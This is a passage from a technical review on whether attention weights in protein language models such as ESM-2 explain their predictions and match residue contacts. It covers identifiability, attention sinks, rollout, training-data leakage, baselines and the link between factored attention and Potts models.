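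Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is a plausible account. They are much more cautious about faithful explanation, and say the existence of alternative weights should make people hesitate to treat attention as the one true explanation of a model's decision.

Rival weights may be harder to find on tasks with more possible answers. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the same training method to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the method did not produce different weights. Predicting a hidden residue, with 20 possible answers, may be closer to these tasks than to sorting reviews into good and bad, but results on text do not establish the result for proteins.

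### One attention layer or hundreds of heads

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the dispute mostly concerns recurrent classifiers with a single attention mechanism. In these models, information moves between words before it reaches the attention layer, so attention may be dispensable. The design of protein transformers partly supports using attention as an explanation. In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between positions, so if changing residue 60 alters the prediction at hidden residue 10, the effect must have travelled through attention.

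However, the effect could have reached residue 10 without passing through a contact head. ESM-2 has hundreds of heads, and many combinations of them could have carried the effect, including by indirect routes through other residues.

The closest equivalent of Jain and Wallace's correlation test in protein models is Thorstenson's comparison of attention with the categorical Jacobian, in which the two methods mostly selected the same residue pairs. This agreement looks much stronger than the weak correlations in recurrent classifiers, but those were measured with Kendall's τ rather than overlap among top pairs. Thorstenson had also chosen the heads for their agreement with contacts, and the Jacobian's top pairs are mostly contacts too, so the overlap would be high even if other heads carried the effects that the Jacobian measures.

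### More weights than output values

In a transformer, different attention weights can produce exactly the same output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (*On Identifiability in Transformers*, 2019) proved that this can happen whenever the sequence has sufficiently more tokens than the head's value vectors have dimensions. They call such weights non-identifiable, because the head's output does not determine them.

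The 650-million-parameter ESM-2 represents each residue by 1,280 numbers and divides them among 20 heads, so each head's value vectors have 1,280/20 = 64 entries. For a protein of 200 residues, leaving aside the markers at either end, one row of attention is a list **a** of 200 weights. The values form a matrix V with 200 rows and 64 columns, and the head's output for that row is **a**V. Adding a change **c** to the weights leaves the output the same if

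(**a** + **c**)V = **a**V, which means **c**V = 0.

This is a set of 64 equations with 200 unknowns, so the weights can change in at least 200 − 64 = 136 independent directions without affecting the output. The new weights must still sum to one, so the entries of **c** must sum to zero, which adds one equation and leaves at least 135 directions. The weights must also stay positive, but softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore give the same output. The dimensions alone guarantee this for any chain of 66 residues or more.

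A smaller case shows how misleading the weights could be. Suppose a head with two-entry value vectors attends from one residue to four others.

| | Residue A | Residue B | Residue C | Residue D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value vector | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (3, 3) | |
| One set of weights | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | (2, 2) |
| Another set | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | (2, 2) |

If the residue touches only B and C, the upper set of weights falls on its contacts and the lower set falls elsewhere. The rest of the model receives (2, 2) either way, so the difference cannot affect its output.

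In practice, the weights have less freedom than the count of 135 implies. A weight near zero can hardly go lower, so a row with nearly all its weight on one residue may have almost no room to change. The proof also allows any positive weights that sum to one, including sets the head could never compute. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects to this and counts only alternatives the head can produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter make a similar objection to hand-set weights.

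The model computes exactly one set of attention weights for a given protein, so a readout gets the same contact map every time. Non-identifiability is a problem only when the weights are used to explain the output. If a different pattern of weights would have had exactly the same effect, the observed pattern cannot by itself establish that the contacts mattered to the output.

Brunner and colleagues propose isolating the part of the attention weights that affects the output, which they call effective attention. They subtract from each row of weights the component that has no effect on the output. In BERT, whose heads also have 64-entry value vectors, raw and effective attention are identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens (words, word pieces or markers). The correlation between them falls as texts get longer, up to the data's 128-token limit.

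Effective attention weights can be negative, so they may not form a probability distribution. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a variant that always does. Either version would be a useful test for protein models. If a contact head's precision fell sharply without the ineffective part of its attention, much of the apparent contact signal would be in a part that has no effect on the rest of the model.

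### Large weights on short vectors

A residue's contribution to a head's output depends on both its attention weight and the length of its value vector. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measure ‖αf(x)‖, the attention weight α times the length of f(x), where f(x) is the value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it.

In the worked example from the start of the report, residue 1 gives residue 4 a weight of 0.76. Residue 4 could still contribute less than residues 1 and 3 if its vector were short enough compared with theirs.

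| | Residue 1 | Residue 2 | Residue 3 | Residue 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Length of transformed vector | 5.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Size of contribution | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Kobayashi and colleagues found the same effect in BERT, mainly for tokens that carry little meaning. They measured the rank correlation between weights and vector lengths on 992 Wikipedia passages. It was −0.69 for the separator, a marker that BERT's input format places after each paragraph, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops. For ordinary words, weights and lengths were nearly unrelated (−0.06). Within a head, vector lengths typically varied by about 22% around their mean.

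If protein models behave similarly, variation in vector length would rarely change the ranking of ordinary residues much. A 22% variation would often reverse the order of weights as close as 0.11 and 0.10, but not of 0.6 and 0.1. A residue's few large weights would therefore be more reliable than the many small ones that a full contact map also uses.

Taking vector length into account can also improve agreement with a known answer. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention to match each English word to its German counterpart. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using the weights alone and 25.0% using the weights multiplied by vector lengths. Two established alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. Researchers could make the same comparison with protein contact maps. If multiplying by vector length raised precision,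 the model would be passing on more information from contacting residues than the weights suggest.

### Weight on uninformative tokens

Short value vectors on heavily weighted tokens may allow a head to add almost nothing when no token is relevant. Softmax forces each row of weights to sum to one, so the head must always put its weight somewhere, but a token with a very short value vector contributes little even at a high weight. Researchers use the term "attention sink" for a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little information. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), sinks occur across many transformer designs, typically on separators and opening tokens in text models and on background patches in image models.

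*Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that the marker at the end of the source sentence receives about 83% of the attention from the part of the model that writes the translation, while content words receive only about 12%. Naively treating attention as a measure of importance would make the end marker the most important part of every sentence.

Sinks can be useful, though. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that when a model was always trained with a start marker, removing the marker later eliminated the sink but also made the model much worse. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes recent work arguing that the sink holds structured information about the whole input. A large weight on a marker can therefore be a way of doing nothing or a real source of information, and we can't tell which from the weight alone.

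Protein models also have start and end markers. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) identifies neurons in ESM-3 and ESM Cambrian that respond selectively to the start marker, so these models represent it distinctly. This does not show that their attention heads use the marker as a sink.

A sink on a marker would have little effect on a contact map, because a readout scores only pairs of residues. If the sink were an ordinary residue, the average product correction would reduce its effect on the map. But a sink on a marker could distort the measure that Vig and colleagues used. If the marker took 83% of a row, the residues would share the other 17%, and none could pass the threshold of 0.3. A head could then rank contacts well and still have no weights large enough to count.

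### Mixing in deep layers

Attention heatmaps label each row and column with a residue, but beyond the first layer, a position's vector also contains information from other residues. Serrano and Smith, as well as Jain and Wallace, found that this kind of mixing made attention less reliable in recurrent models. Brunner and colleagues measured the mixing in BERT, using gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to the vector at each position.

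| After layer | Median contribution of the position's own token | Positions where another token contributes more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 (last) | 10.7% | 30% |

The last layer's vectors still contain information about the original token's identity, since a simple linear transformation of them recovered 93% of the input tokens. Most of the mixing was also local, with the nearest neighbours contributing more than distant tokens at every depth.

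The best contact heads tend to be in deep layers, where the vector at each position already mixes information from many positions. A weight from position 60 to position 10 therefore links two mixtures. The accuracy of the contact maps suggests that each vector still carries information specific to its position, since completely blended vectors could not mark contacts to within a residue or two. But the maps do not show what information passes between the positions. It might be the identity of residue 10, a summary of the strand around it, or something about the protein family that many positions share.

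### Attention rollout

Attention rollout tries to trace weights back to the original input. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced it along with a related method, attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each input token. In its usual form, rollout averages the heads in each layer to get a matrix A, then computes

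R = ½(A_N + I) × … × ½(A₂ + I) × ½(A₁ + I)

for a model with N layers. The identity matrix I represents the residual connection, by which each position keeps its own vector and adds the attention output to it. Giving the two equal shares is an assumption.

Suppose that in layer 1 residue 2 gives a weight of 0.9 to residue 1 and 0.1 to itself, while residues 1 and 3 attend only to themselves. In layer 2, residue 3 gives 0.8 to residue 2 and 0.2 to itself. After averaging with the identity, residue 2's row in layer 1 is (0.45, 0.55, 0), and residue 3's row in layer 2 is (0, 0.4, 0.6). Rollout for residue 3 is then

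0.4 × (0.45, 0.55, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.18, 0.22, 0.60).

Residue 3 never attends to residue 1, but rollout gives residue 1 a share of 0.18 because residue 1's information could have reached residue 3 through residue 2.

Rollout deals with mixing but not with the other objections. It uses only the attention weights, so it ignores the lengths of the value vectors and the processing between attention layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) stresses that rollout describes propagation through attention, not the exact changes in the model's vectors. Rollout also gives the same answer whichever output one wants to explain, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image classifiers. In a protein model, it would give the same explanation for why lysine is likely at position 10 as for why glutamate is unlikely there.

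Tests of rollout have had mixed results. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) reports that rollout matches gradient-based importance better than raw attention does. But in *AtMan* (2023), rollout scored well below a method that perturbs the model's attention and measures the effect on the output. Rollout's average precision was 43.6 on images, compared with 65.5 for the perturbation method, and 23.1 on questions about a text, compared with 73.7. Rollout was at a disadvantage because it was designed for classifiers and the test used models that generate text.

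Averaging the heads is a particular drawback for contacts. Thorstenson found that averaging all the heads in ESM-2 gives a much less precise map than averaging a selected few, and rollout in its usual form would start from similarly diluted averages. Rollout can be applied to separate heads, but then one has to choose which heads to follow through the layers.

### Which objections apply to protein models

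The evidence behind these objections comes from different kinds of model, and some of it transfers to proteins better than the rest.

| Objection | Evidence from | Does it apply to protein transformers? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention disagrees with gradients and deletion | Recurrent text classifiers | Uncertain: selected heads overlap well with substitution effects |
| Swapped weights leave the prediction unchanged | Recurrent text classifiers | Not established: attention is the only route between positions, but there are many heads |
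| The output does not determine the weights | Mathematical proof | Yes, for chains of 66 residues or more with 64-entry heads |
| Large weights can fall on short vectors | BERT and a translation model | Yes in principle, but the size of the effect is unknown |
| Weight collects on uninformative tokens | Text, translation and image models | Probably, though contact maps leave out the markers |
| Deep vectors mix many positions | BERT | Yes, though contact maps suggest that positions remain meaningful |

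These objections apply only to the claim that attention weights explain the model's output. They don't undermine the findings that some weights coincide with contacts and that a readout can recover a contact map, because researchers test those findings by comparing attention with known structures, without using the model's output.

Whether attention weights explain a model's output is still disputed for text models, as *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes. Some applied work defends attention as a partial explanation. For example, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) supports its attention scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences from a legal case and checking whether the prediction changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) takes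 the stricter view that attention patterns can suggest hypotheses about a model but only interventions can test them. The legal study's defence of attention also depends on an intervention, so the two positions are closer than they seem.

Work on proteins has relied more on matching attention patterns to known biology. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design* (Hunklinger and Ferruz, 2025) describes a common procedure in which researchers search the attention heads for a known biological property and, if they find it, conclude that the model has captured it. One study it reviews found that heavily attended residues in a model of T-cell receptors, which are immune proteins, overlapped significantly with hydrogen bonds. Another used attention in ESM models to predict allosteric sites, where binding affects a distant part of the protein. A third found attention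 scores inadequate for interpreting predictions of how strongly a compound binds to a protein. The first two results make attention more plausible as a guide to biology, but neither shows that the model's predictions depend on attention.

Hunklinger and Ferruz likewise write that even if attention captures the relevant interactions between residues, there is no guarantee that the model uses them when it generates a sequence. They cite a study of text models in which replacing input-dependent attention with fixed patterns reduced performance by only 8% on average across six benchmarks. A fixed pattern cannot mark the contacts of a particular protein, so a similarly small loss in a protein model would suggest that its contact heads matter little for the task. But text models can often do well using nearby words and general topic, while recovering a hidden residue may depend much more on specific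 distant positions. To settle the question, researchers would need to disable contact heads in protein models and measure how much worse the predictions become.

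## How much of the agreement survives stricter tests

Attention weights can match contacts whether or not they explain the model's output. The published figures could overstate the match, because the models may have trained on close relatives of the test proteins and because some contacts are easy to guess. The figures could also understate it if some apparent errors are real contacts that the reference structure does not show.

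### Overlap with the training data

Most proteins with known structures, or their close relatives, are also in the databases that supply the training sequences. This overlap, called leakage, matters less here than in most of machine learning because the training data contain no structures, so the model cannot have memorised a contact map. Researchers also accept fitting a Potts model to the same protein family they test it on. Overlap therefore doesn't undermine evidence that some weights coincide with contacts, but it makes precision on familiar proteins a less reliable guide to precision on new ones.

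Thorstenson built a cleaner test set from CAMEO, a project that continually tests structure-prediction programs on newly solved proteins. He started with 553 proteins whose structures became available from September 2022 onwards, after the release of ESM-2's training data. He searched for relatives of each one in UniRef50, the database ESM-2 trained on, and discarded any protein with a match of at least 50% identity over at least 80% of its length. Only 56 proteins remained, and 39 of them had at least 75 residues, the minimum for scoring long-range contacts. Thorstenson used ten of the 39 to choose the attention heads and the other 29 for evaluation.

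The table gives long-range precision at L/2 for the 650-million-parameter ESM-2. The last row covers free-modelling targets (those with no similar known structure) from CASP14, a 2020 structure-prediction contest.

| Test proteins | Average of ten heads | Best single head | Categorical Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older benchmark (200) | 0.762 | 0.678 | 0.733 |
| Filtered CAMEO (29) | 0.459 | 0.396 | 0.369 |
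| CASP14 free-modelling (14) | 0.166 | 0.145 | 0.103 |

The ten-head average drops by 30 points from the older benchmark to the filtered proteins, and the Jacobian drops by 36. The 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, ProtT5-XL and ESM-1b show similar drops, of 31 to 33 points for the average and 34 to 37 for the Jacobian. But all four models were tested on the same 29 proteins, so their results are not independent.

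### Why the drop does not measure leakage

At least four things could contribute to the drop:

drop in precision = leakage + harder proteins + a different definition of contact + sampling error

Thorstenson calls the drop an upper bound on the effect of leakage, because the new proteins are also harder. The filter probably makes them harder, since it keeps only proteins with no close relative in UniRef50. Such proteins are likely to come from small families, so the model has had few related sequences to learn from.

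The filter may also be stricter than necessary. Thorstenson searched a 2025 release of UniRef50 because the 2021 release used to train ESM-2 is not readily searchable. A natural protein whose sequence entered the database in 2023 would match itself and be removed, even if ESM-2 had never trained on anything like it. The 10% pass rate therefore probably overstates how many recent proteins resembled ESM-2's training data. The filter also makes the 29 test proteins unusual, and some may be designed proteins with no natural relatives.

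The CASP14 results show that difficulty can greatly affect precision. Precision is far lower on these proteins than on the filtered set, even though they became public before the release of ESM-2's training data and Thorstenson did not apply the similarity filter to them. An earlier comparison by Rao and colleagues is even more useful because it includes Gremlin, which fits each family from scratch and so cannot have memorised anything in pretraining. On their main test set, long-range precision at L/2 was 53.3% for ESM-1b and 52.2% for Gremlin. On 15 free-modelling targets from CASP13, the previous contest, it was 25.0% and 23.4%. Gremlin's precision fell by nearly 29 points, about as much as ESM-1b's.

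The definition of contact also changed. Thorstenson measured between Cβ atoms on the older benchmark and between Cα atoms on the CAMEO proteins, with a cutoff of 8 Å both times. The switch to Cα probably lowered precision a little, because side chains packed between two helices often point towards each other, so their Cβ atoms are closer together than their Cα atoms.

With only 29 proteins, sampling error could be large. If precision varied between proteins with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average would have a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. The comparison between readouts is more reliable because every readout is scored on the same proteins. The ten-head average scored 9 points higher than the Jacobian (p < 0.001), while the best single head and the Jacobian did not differ significantly.

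Some leakage may also remain. Two proteins can share a fold even when well under 50% of their residues are identical, and Thorstenson did not filter out shared folds. If training on proteins with the same fold helps the model, precision on a new fold could be lower than 0.459. The 30 points are therefore an upper bound only on the effect of the overlap that the filter removes.

### Training with and without a group of proteins

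A more direct test is to train the same model twice, once without a particular group of proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) trained models with ESM-2's architecture on the full data and on the same data without viral proteins, then fitted a regression to the attention maps and tested it on the structures of viral proteins.

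| Model size | Change in long-range precision at L on viral proteins |
|---|---|
| 150 million parameters | −1.58 points |
| 650 million | −1.70 points |
| 3 billion | −2.80 points |

The losses are statistically significant (p < 10⁻⁷), but they are at most about a tenth as large as the drop on the CAMEO proteins. Precision on non-viral proteins did not fall, and it rose slightly in the two largest models.

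This experiment probably underestimates the effect of exposure. The filter removed viral proteins but not their relatives in other organisms, so the model could still learn about some of the families. ESM-2 is also relatively weak on viral proteins, so its precision had less room to fall. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once. They used 150,000 steps instead of ESM-2's 500,000, and they expect longer training to increase the effects.

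Extra exposure to a protein family does not help much either. When Rao and colleagues trained ESM-1b further on the sequences of 380 families, long-range precision at L rose by an average of only 1.6 points. Those families were probably already in the model's training data, so this result is better evidence about repeated exposure than about first exposure.

Larger models may depend more on having trained on similar proteins. The loss on viral proteins grew with model size. Thorstenson found that the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 scored 2.8 points higher than the 650-million-parameter version on the older benchmark, but only 0.4 points higher on the filtered proteins, and attributes part of the larger model's lead to memorisation. But with 29 proteins, a difference of two or three points could easily be noise.

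Thorstenson also suggests that memorisation explains why the Jacobian beats the best single head on the older benchmark but not on the filtered proteins. The difficulty of the proteins is at least as good an explanation, because the Jacobian also falls behind the single head on the unfiltered CASP14 targets.

### Chance rates at different separations

A precision figure means little unless it is compared with the precision of random guessing. Vig and colleagues compared every head with a single background rate, the 1.3% of residue pairs that are in contact. But residues near each other in the chain touch more often than distant ones, so the right background rate depends on how far apart in the chain the residues linked by a head's attention are. This example uses a 150-residue protein with made-up numbers of contacts.

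| Separation in the chain | Pairs | Contacts | Chance of picking a contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 11 positions | 849 | 60 | 7.1% |
| 12 to 23 | 1,590 | 75 | 4.7% |
| 24 or more | 8,001 | 165 | 2.1% |
| All of these pairs | 10,440 | 300 | 2.9% |

If all of a head's large weights joined residues 6 to 11 positions apart, placing them at random within that range would put 7.1% of them on contacts, more than twice the overall rate. A fair baseline would therefore use the contact rate at each large weight's own separation. Vig and colleagues did not report such a baseline, so the advantage over chance implied by their figures, 34 to 49 times, may be too high. However, correcting for separation could not plausibly account for a share of 63%.

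Thorstenson, like Rao and colleagues, avoids most of this problem by scoring long-range pairs separately. Neither reports how often random picks would be right, but Taylor and Sadowski's fit allows a rough estimate. It predicts about 225 contacts in a domain of 100 residues and 546 in one of 200. Even if all of these contacts were long-range, random picks among the long-range pairs would be right only about 8% of the time in the smaller domain and 4% in the larger one.

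When a study compares two predicted maps instead of a map with a structure, the relevant chance rate is the share of pairs that two random selections would have in common. Batra and Keluskar give this rate for their relabelling test on ubiquitin, a protein of 76 residues. They compare the top 38 of 2,080 candidate pairs before and after relabelling, so two random selections would share 38/2,080 of their pairs on average, or 1.8%.

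### Untrained and shuffled models

An untrained model shows how much of a result comes from the architecture and the readout. Vig and colleagues could not use one because it produced no weights above their threshold, so they shuffled the trained model's weights instead. The shuffled weights also show how much a score can rise just because researchers report the best of many heads. Vig and colleagues made this comparison in TapeBert, measuring the share of a head's attention that goes to particular amino acids.

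| Amino acid | Share of all residues | Best head, shuffled weights | Best head, real weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alanine | 7.9% | 12.1% | 25.5% |
| Arginine | 5.2% | 8.4% | 63.2% |
| Asparagine | 4.3% | 6.7% | 44.8% |
| Aspartic acid | 5.8% | 10.7% | 79.9% |

When the attention weights are shuffled into random positions, picking the best of 144 heads still nearly doubles the score for aspartic acid. For glutamine, the best shuffled head scored higher than the best real one, which reached only 7.1%. Nearly doubling the 1.3% contact rate, however, would explain very little of the 44.7% for TapeBert's best contact head.

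Shuffling weights after training cannot show what a regression would find in an untrained network. Pencharz ran that control for antibodies, and the untrained model's predictions had no visible pattern. Neither Rao and colleagues nor Thorstenson report an untrained model for proteins in general. Trained models with the same number of heads give different results, so the regression alone is unlikely to supply the contacts, but testing an untrained ESM-2 would be more direct and take little compute.

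### A map that fits the whole family

The most demanding baseline is a family-average contact map. A researcher would take the known structures of the test protein's relatives, excluding the protein itself, and score each pair of positions by how often the two are in contact. Related proteins have similar folds, so this map could be very accurate without using anything specific to the test protein.

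Suppose the attention readout gets 76 of a protein's top 100 pairs right and the family average gets 72. The readout would still have found real contacts without structures, but at most a small part of its success would show that it responds to features of this particular protein. If the family average got only 40 right, the same 76 would be much stronger evidence that it does.

None of the three main studies of general proteins reports this baseline.

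| Study | Chance rate | Untrained or shuffled control | Family-average map | Control for leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | One rate for all separations | Shuffled weights | No | No |
| Rao and colleagues | No | No | No | 15 proteins newer than the training data |
| Thorstenson | No | No | No | 29 filtered proteins |

The closest result is Pencharz's for antibodies, where the trained models did no better than an untrained one on the rarest contacts. Antibodies are an extreme case because they all share one fold, so other protein families may not show the same weakness.

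Rao and colleagues also ran different sequences from the same alignment through ESM-1b. The precision of the contact maps varied considerably, and the original test sequence did not always give the best map. ESM-1b's map therefore depends on the input sequence, whereas a Potts model produces one fixed map per family. But the variation could be error. Showing that the maps are specific to each protein would require checking that each map matches its own protein's structure better than it matches the structures of relatives.

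The other result concerns memorised positions. A model might store that residues 30 and 70 touch in a certain family, but that rule would fail if the numbering changed. Rao and colleagues inserted runs of alanine into 1,000 sequences and found that ESM-1b's precision held up with as many as 256 extra residues at either end, or 64 in the middle. TAPE was more fragile, and in one protein, adding eight alanines at the start lowered its precision by 12 points. ESM-1b, at least, does not depend on fixed position numbers, although it could still recognise a family from its residues.

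### Shared ancestry

Residues at two positions can also vary together because related proteins inherited them together. Suppose an ancestral protein gave rise to two lineages. In one, position 5 happened to become valine and position 90 serine, while the other kept leucine and alanine. If an alignment contains 500 descendants from each lineage and neither position has changed since, the residue at position 5 predicts the one at position 90 perfectly. The mutual information is 1 bit, more than the 0.76 bits in the lysine–glutamate example, even though the two residues may be far apart in the fold.

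This correlation helps a model fill in a hidden residue just as a contact would, so attention could pick it up too. *Protein language models trained on multiple sequence alignments learn phylogenetic relationships* (Lupo, Sgarbossa and Bitbol, 2022) tests whether attention between two sequences in the MSA Transformer's column heads reflects how closely the sequences are related. It measures relatedness by Hamming distance, the fraction of positions at which the two sequences differ.

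For each of 15 protein families, Lupo and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted the distance between sequences from the attention between them. They fitted it on 70% of the sequences and tested it on the rest. It explained more than 84% of the variation in distance (R² > 0.84) in every family. The useful heads were similar across families, so they also fitted a single regression to 12 of the families. Its median R² across all 15 was 0.6. A network with random parameters did far worse, although still better than guessing.

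This result does not show that shared ancestry distorts contact maps, because those maps come from the row heads. To test whether it does, Lupo and colleagues fitted a Potts model to each protein family and used it to generate two sets of artificial sequences. They generated the sequences in one set independently and evolved those in the other along an evolutionary tree inferred from the natural sequences. Both sets were generated with the same couplings, and the strongest couplings stood in for contacts.

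They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen contact ranks above a randomly chosen non-contact. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | AUC without shared ancestry | AUC with shared ancestry | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potts model fitted to the artificial sequences | 0.88 | 0.64 | 27% |
| MSA Transformer | 0.75 | 0.68 | 10% |

The Potts method does better than the MSA Transformer when the sequences have no shared ancestry, as expected, because a Potts model generated the data. Adding shared ancestry reverses the result. Natural alignments always contain shared ancestry, so the MSA Transformer's greater resistance to its effects may be one reason the model's contact maps are more precise than those from Potts models.

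However, its AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.54 in the zinc-finger family PF00096. That score was the same as the Potts method's and barely better than guessing. The results also may not apply to ESM-2, which processes one sequence at a time and has no column heads to keep ancestry separate from contacts.

One side result suggests that the MSA Transformer's maps contain more than the correlations in its input. Fitting the original Potts models had blurred some features of the real structures, such as particular helices and strands, but some of these became clearer again in the MSA Transformer's maps of the artificial sequences. That detail probably came from pretraining, since the artificial alignments could hardly have supplied it. Lupo and colleagues suggest that the model has learned what contact maps generally look like.

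### Errors that turn out to be contacts

A reference structure usually shows one chain in one shape, so a predicted pair can count as an error even if the two residues touch. The clearest example from Rao and colleagues is the protein in structure 5mlt, which pairs up with a copy of itself. ESM-1b predicted a cluster of contacts around residues 215 and 415 that is missing from the map of the single chain but appears in the map of contacts between the two copies.

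Their second example suggests that such errors are not always real contacts. CTCF is a protein built from repeated units, and ESM-1b predicted a band of contacts between residues about 30 positions apart. Gremlin predicted this band and several more like it. Coevolution methods often produce such bands in repeat proteins. Because the units resemble one another, a method can pair a residue with its real partner's counterpart in the next unit.

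Rao and colleagues did not measure how often either case occurs. They did find that 52.5% of proteins had at least one wrongly predicted contact that had a probability of at least 0.9 and lay more than four steps from any true contact on the map.

Later work on protein complexes makes it more credible that attention reflects contacts between chains in general. *Deep Learning for Protein Complex Prediction and Design* (2026) describes a predictor that uses the MSA Transformer's row attention to find contacts between two chains. On 32 pairs of chains, 31% of its top ten predictions were correct, compared with 15% for the earlier program BIPSPI. The MSA Transformer was trained only on alignments of single chains. However, the predictor was trained to map this attention to contacts between chains, so the 31% is not the precision of the raw attention weights.

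Counting how many errors are real would be straightforward. For proteins with a known complex, researchers could check how many of the confident but apparently wrong predictions match a contact between chains. They would need to compare that number with the matches among random non-contacting pairs with the same separation in the chain, because a large interface would produce some matches by chance. The same test would work for proteins solved in two different shapes. Rao and colleagues did not look for contacts that exist only in another shape, so their results don't show how many errors such contacts could explain.

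### What remains of the two claims about contacts

Some attention weights still coincide with contacts under all of these tests. On the filtered CAMEO proteins, 40% of the best single head's top long-range pairs are real contacts. That is about five times the maximum expected by chance in a domain of 100 residues, and far more than leakage or shared ancestry could explain.

A readout can still recover a contact map under stricter tests, but less accurately for proteins with few known relatives. For proteins from large, well-studied families, about three-quarters of the top L/2 pairs are contacts. This falls to under half for proteins without close relatives in the databases, and to about one in six for the hardest targets. The experiments with viral proteins and with Gremlin suggest that most of this decline is due to a shortage of related sequences and to harder proteins, not to memorisation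 of the test proteins. Without a family-average baseline, it is still unclear how much of even the best maps is specific to the protein rather than common to its family.

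## Whether the signal is coevolution or familiar residue patterns

A model trained only on sequences could have learned about contacts in two ways. It may have learned which residues vary together across a family, as a Potts model does, or it may associate familiar arrangements of residues with certain contacts. Zhang and colleagues argue that ESM-2 stores coevolution statistics, while Batra and Keluskar argue that contact prediction in these models is pattern matching on particular amino acids. Both explanations could be true, because a model could store coevolution statistics and use familiar residues to look them up.

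### Attention weights that depend only on position

An ordinary attention head computes its queries and keys from vectors that encode both a residue's position and its amino acid. In *Interpreting Potts and Transformer Protein Models Through the Lens of Simplified Attention*, Bhattacharya, Thomas and colleagues (2021) introduced factored attention, in which the weights depend only on position. They trained it on one family's alignment at a time. Every sequence in the family then has the same attention map, and the amino acids affect only the values.

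Let Aʰᵢⱼ be the weight from position i to position j in head h. Let Vʰ(a, b) be the amount by which amino acid b, at the position receiving attention, raises the score of amino acid a at the hidden position. The logit for a at hidden position i is then

Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ Vʰ(a, sⱼ)

where sⱼ is the residue at position j. Adding up over the heads first turns this into

Σⱼ eᵢⱼ(a, sⱼ), where eᵢⱼ(a, b) = Σₕ Aʰᵢⱼ Vʰ(a, b).

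A Potts model computes its logits the same way, by adding up the couplings between position i and every other position. It also has a term for the preferences of position i alone, which factored attention can include separately. Factored attention is therefore a Potts model whose coupling tables are built from shared parts. Couplings have no direction, so Bhattacharya and colleagues average the weights from i to j and from j to i.

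Suppose one head's value table scores pairs of amino acids by electric charge, with +3 for a lysine and a glutamate and −3 for two lysines. The head's attention weights determine which pairs of positions the table applies to, and how strongly.

| Positions | Weight | Coupling, lysine with glutamate | Coupling, lysine with lysine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 60 | 0.8 | +2.4 | −2.4 |
| 25 and 90 | 0.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
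| 10 and 90 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

An ordinary Potts model would have to learn the tables for 10–60 and 25–90 separately, even though both describe the same attraction between charges.

The position maps also have low rank, because each comes from multiplying two matrices with L rows and d columns. This means that a few patterns generate the whole map. With H heads, the layer has H(2Ld + 400) parameters, while a Potts model has 400 for each of its L(L − 1)/2 pairs of positions. For a family 150 residues long, the layer has 1.28 million parameters with 128 heads and d = 32, compared with 4.47 million for the Potts model. The gap widens with length because the number of pairs grows with the square of L.

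This saving barely reduces accuracy. Across 748 protein families, the median precision at L, for pairs at least six positions apart, was 0.46 for factored attention with 256 heads and 0.47 for the Potts model. ProtBERT-BFD, which was trained on many families together, reached 0.48 and did best on families with fewer than 256 sequences. An ordinary single layer of attention did worse on families of every size. This may be partly because Bhattacharya and colleagues computed that layer's contact map using only its position information, leaving out the part that depends on the residues.

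They also tested whether one set of value tables could serve every family. They trained 256 heads on one family, fixed the value tables, and learned only the position maps for the other 747. Precision at L fell by more than 0.05 in only six families, and never by more than 0.11. This suggests the same chemical preferences recur across families. But a table for 20 amino acids has only 400 entries, so 256 unrelated tables could probably combine to approximate many different couplings. Fixing the tables at random values would show how much the learned ones matter.

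Caredda and Pagnani (2025), in *Direct coupling analysis and the attention mechanism*, scored each residue pair by summing its attention weights across heads, without using the value tables. The resulting contact maps were about as accurate as maps from the full couplings, with each method ahead on some families. In factored attention, the weights alone are therefore enough to show where the contacts are.

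### What carries over to ESM-2

In *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2023) proved that training factored attention to fill in hidden residues is mathematically equivalent to pseudolikelihood fitting, the usual way to fit a Potts model. With enough data, this training converges on the true couplings. They tested this on 3,000 artificial sequences of length 20, generated by a Potts model with known interactions. One layer of factored attention recovered the map of interacting positions perfectly, but one layer of ordinary attention recovered it only partly. Three ordinary layers predicted the hidden letters better than one, but no single attention map matched the interactions. The test favoured factored attention because every interacting pair in the artificial data used the same coupling table.

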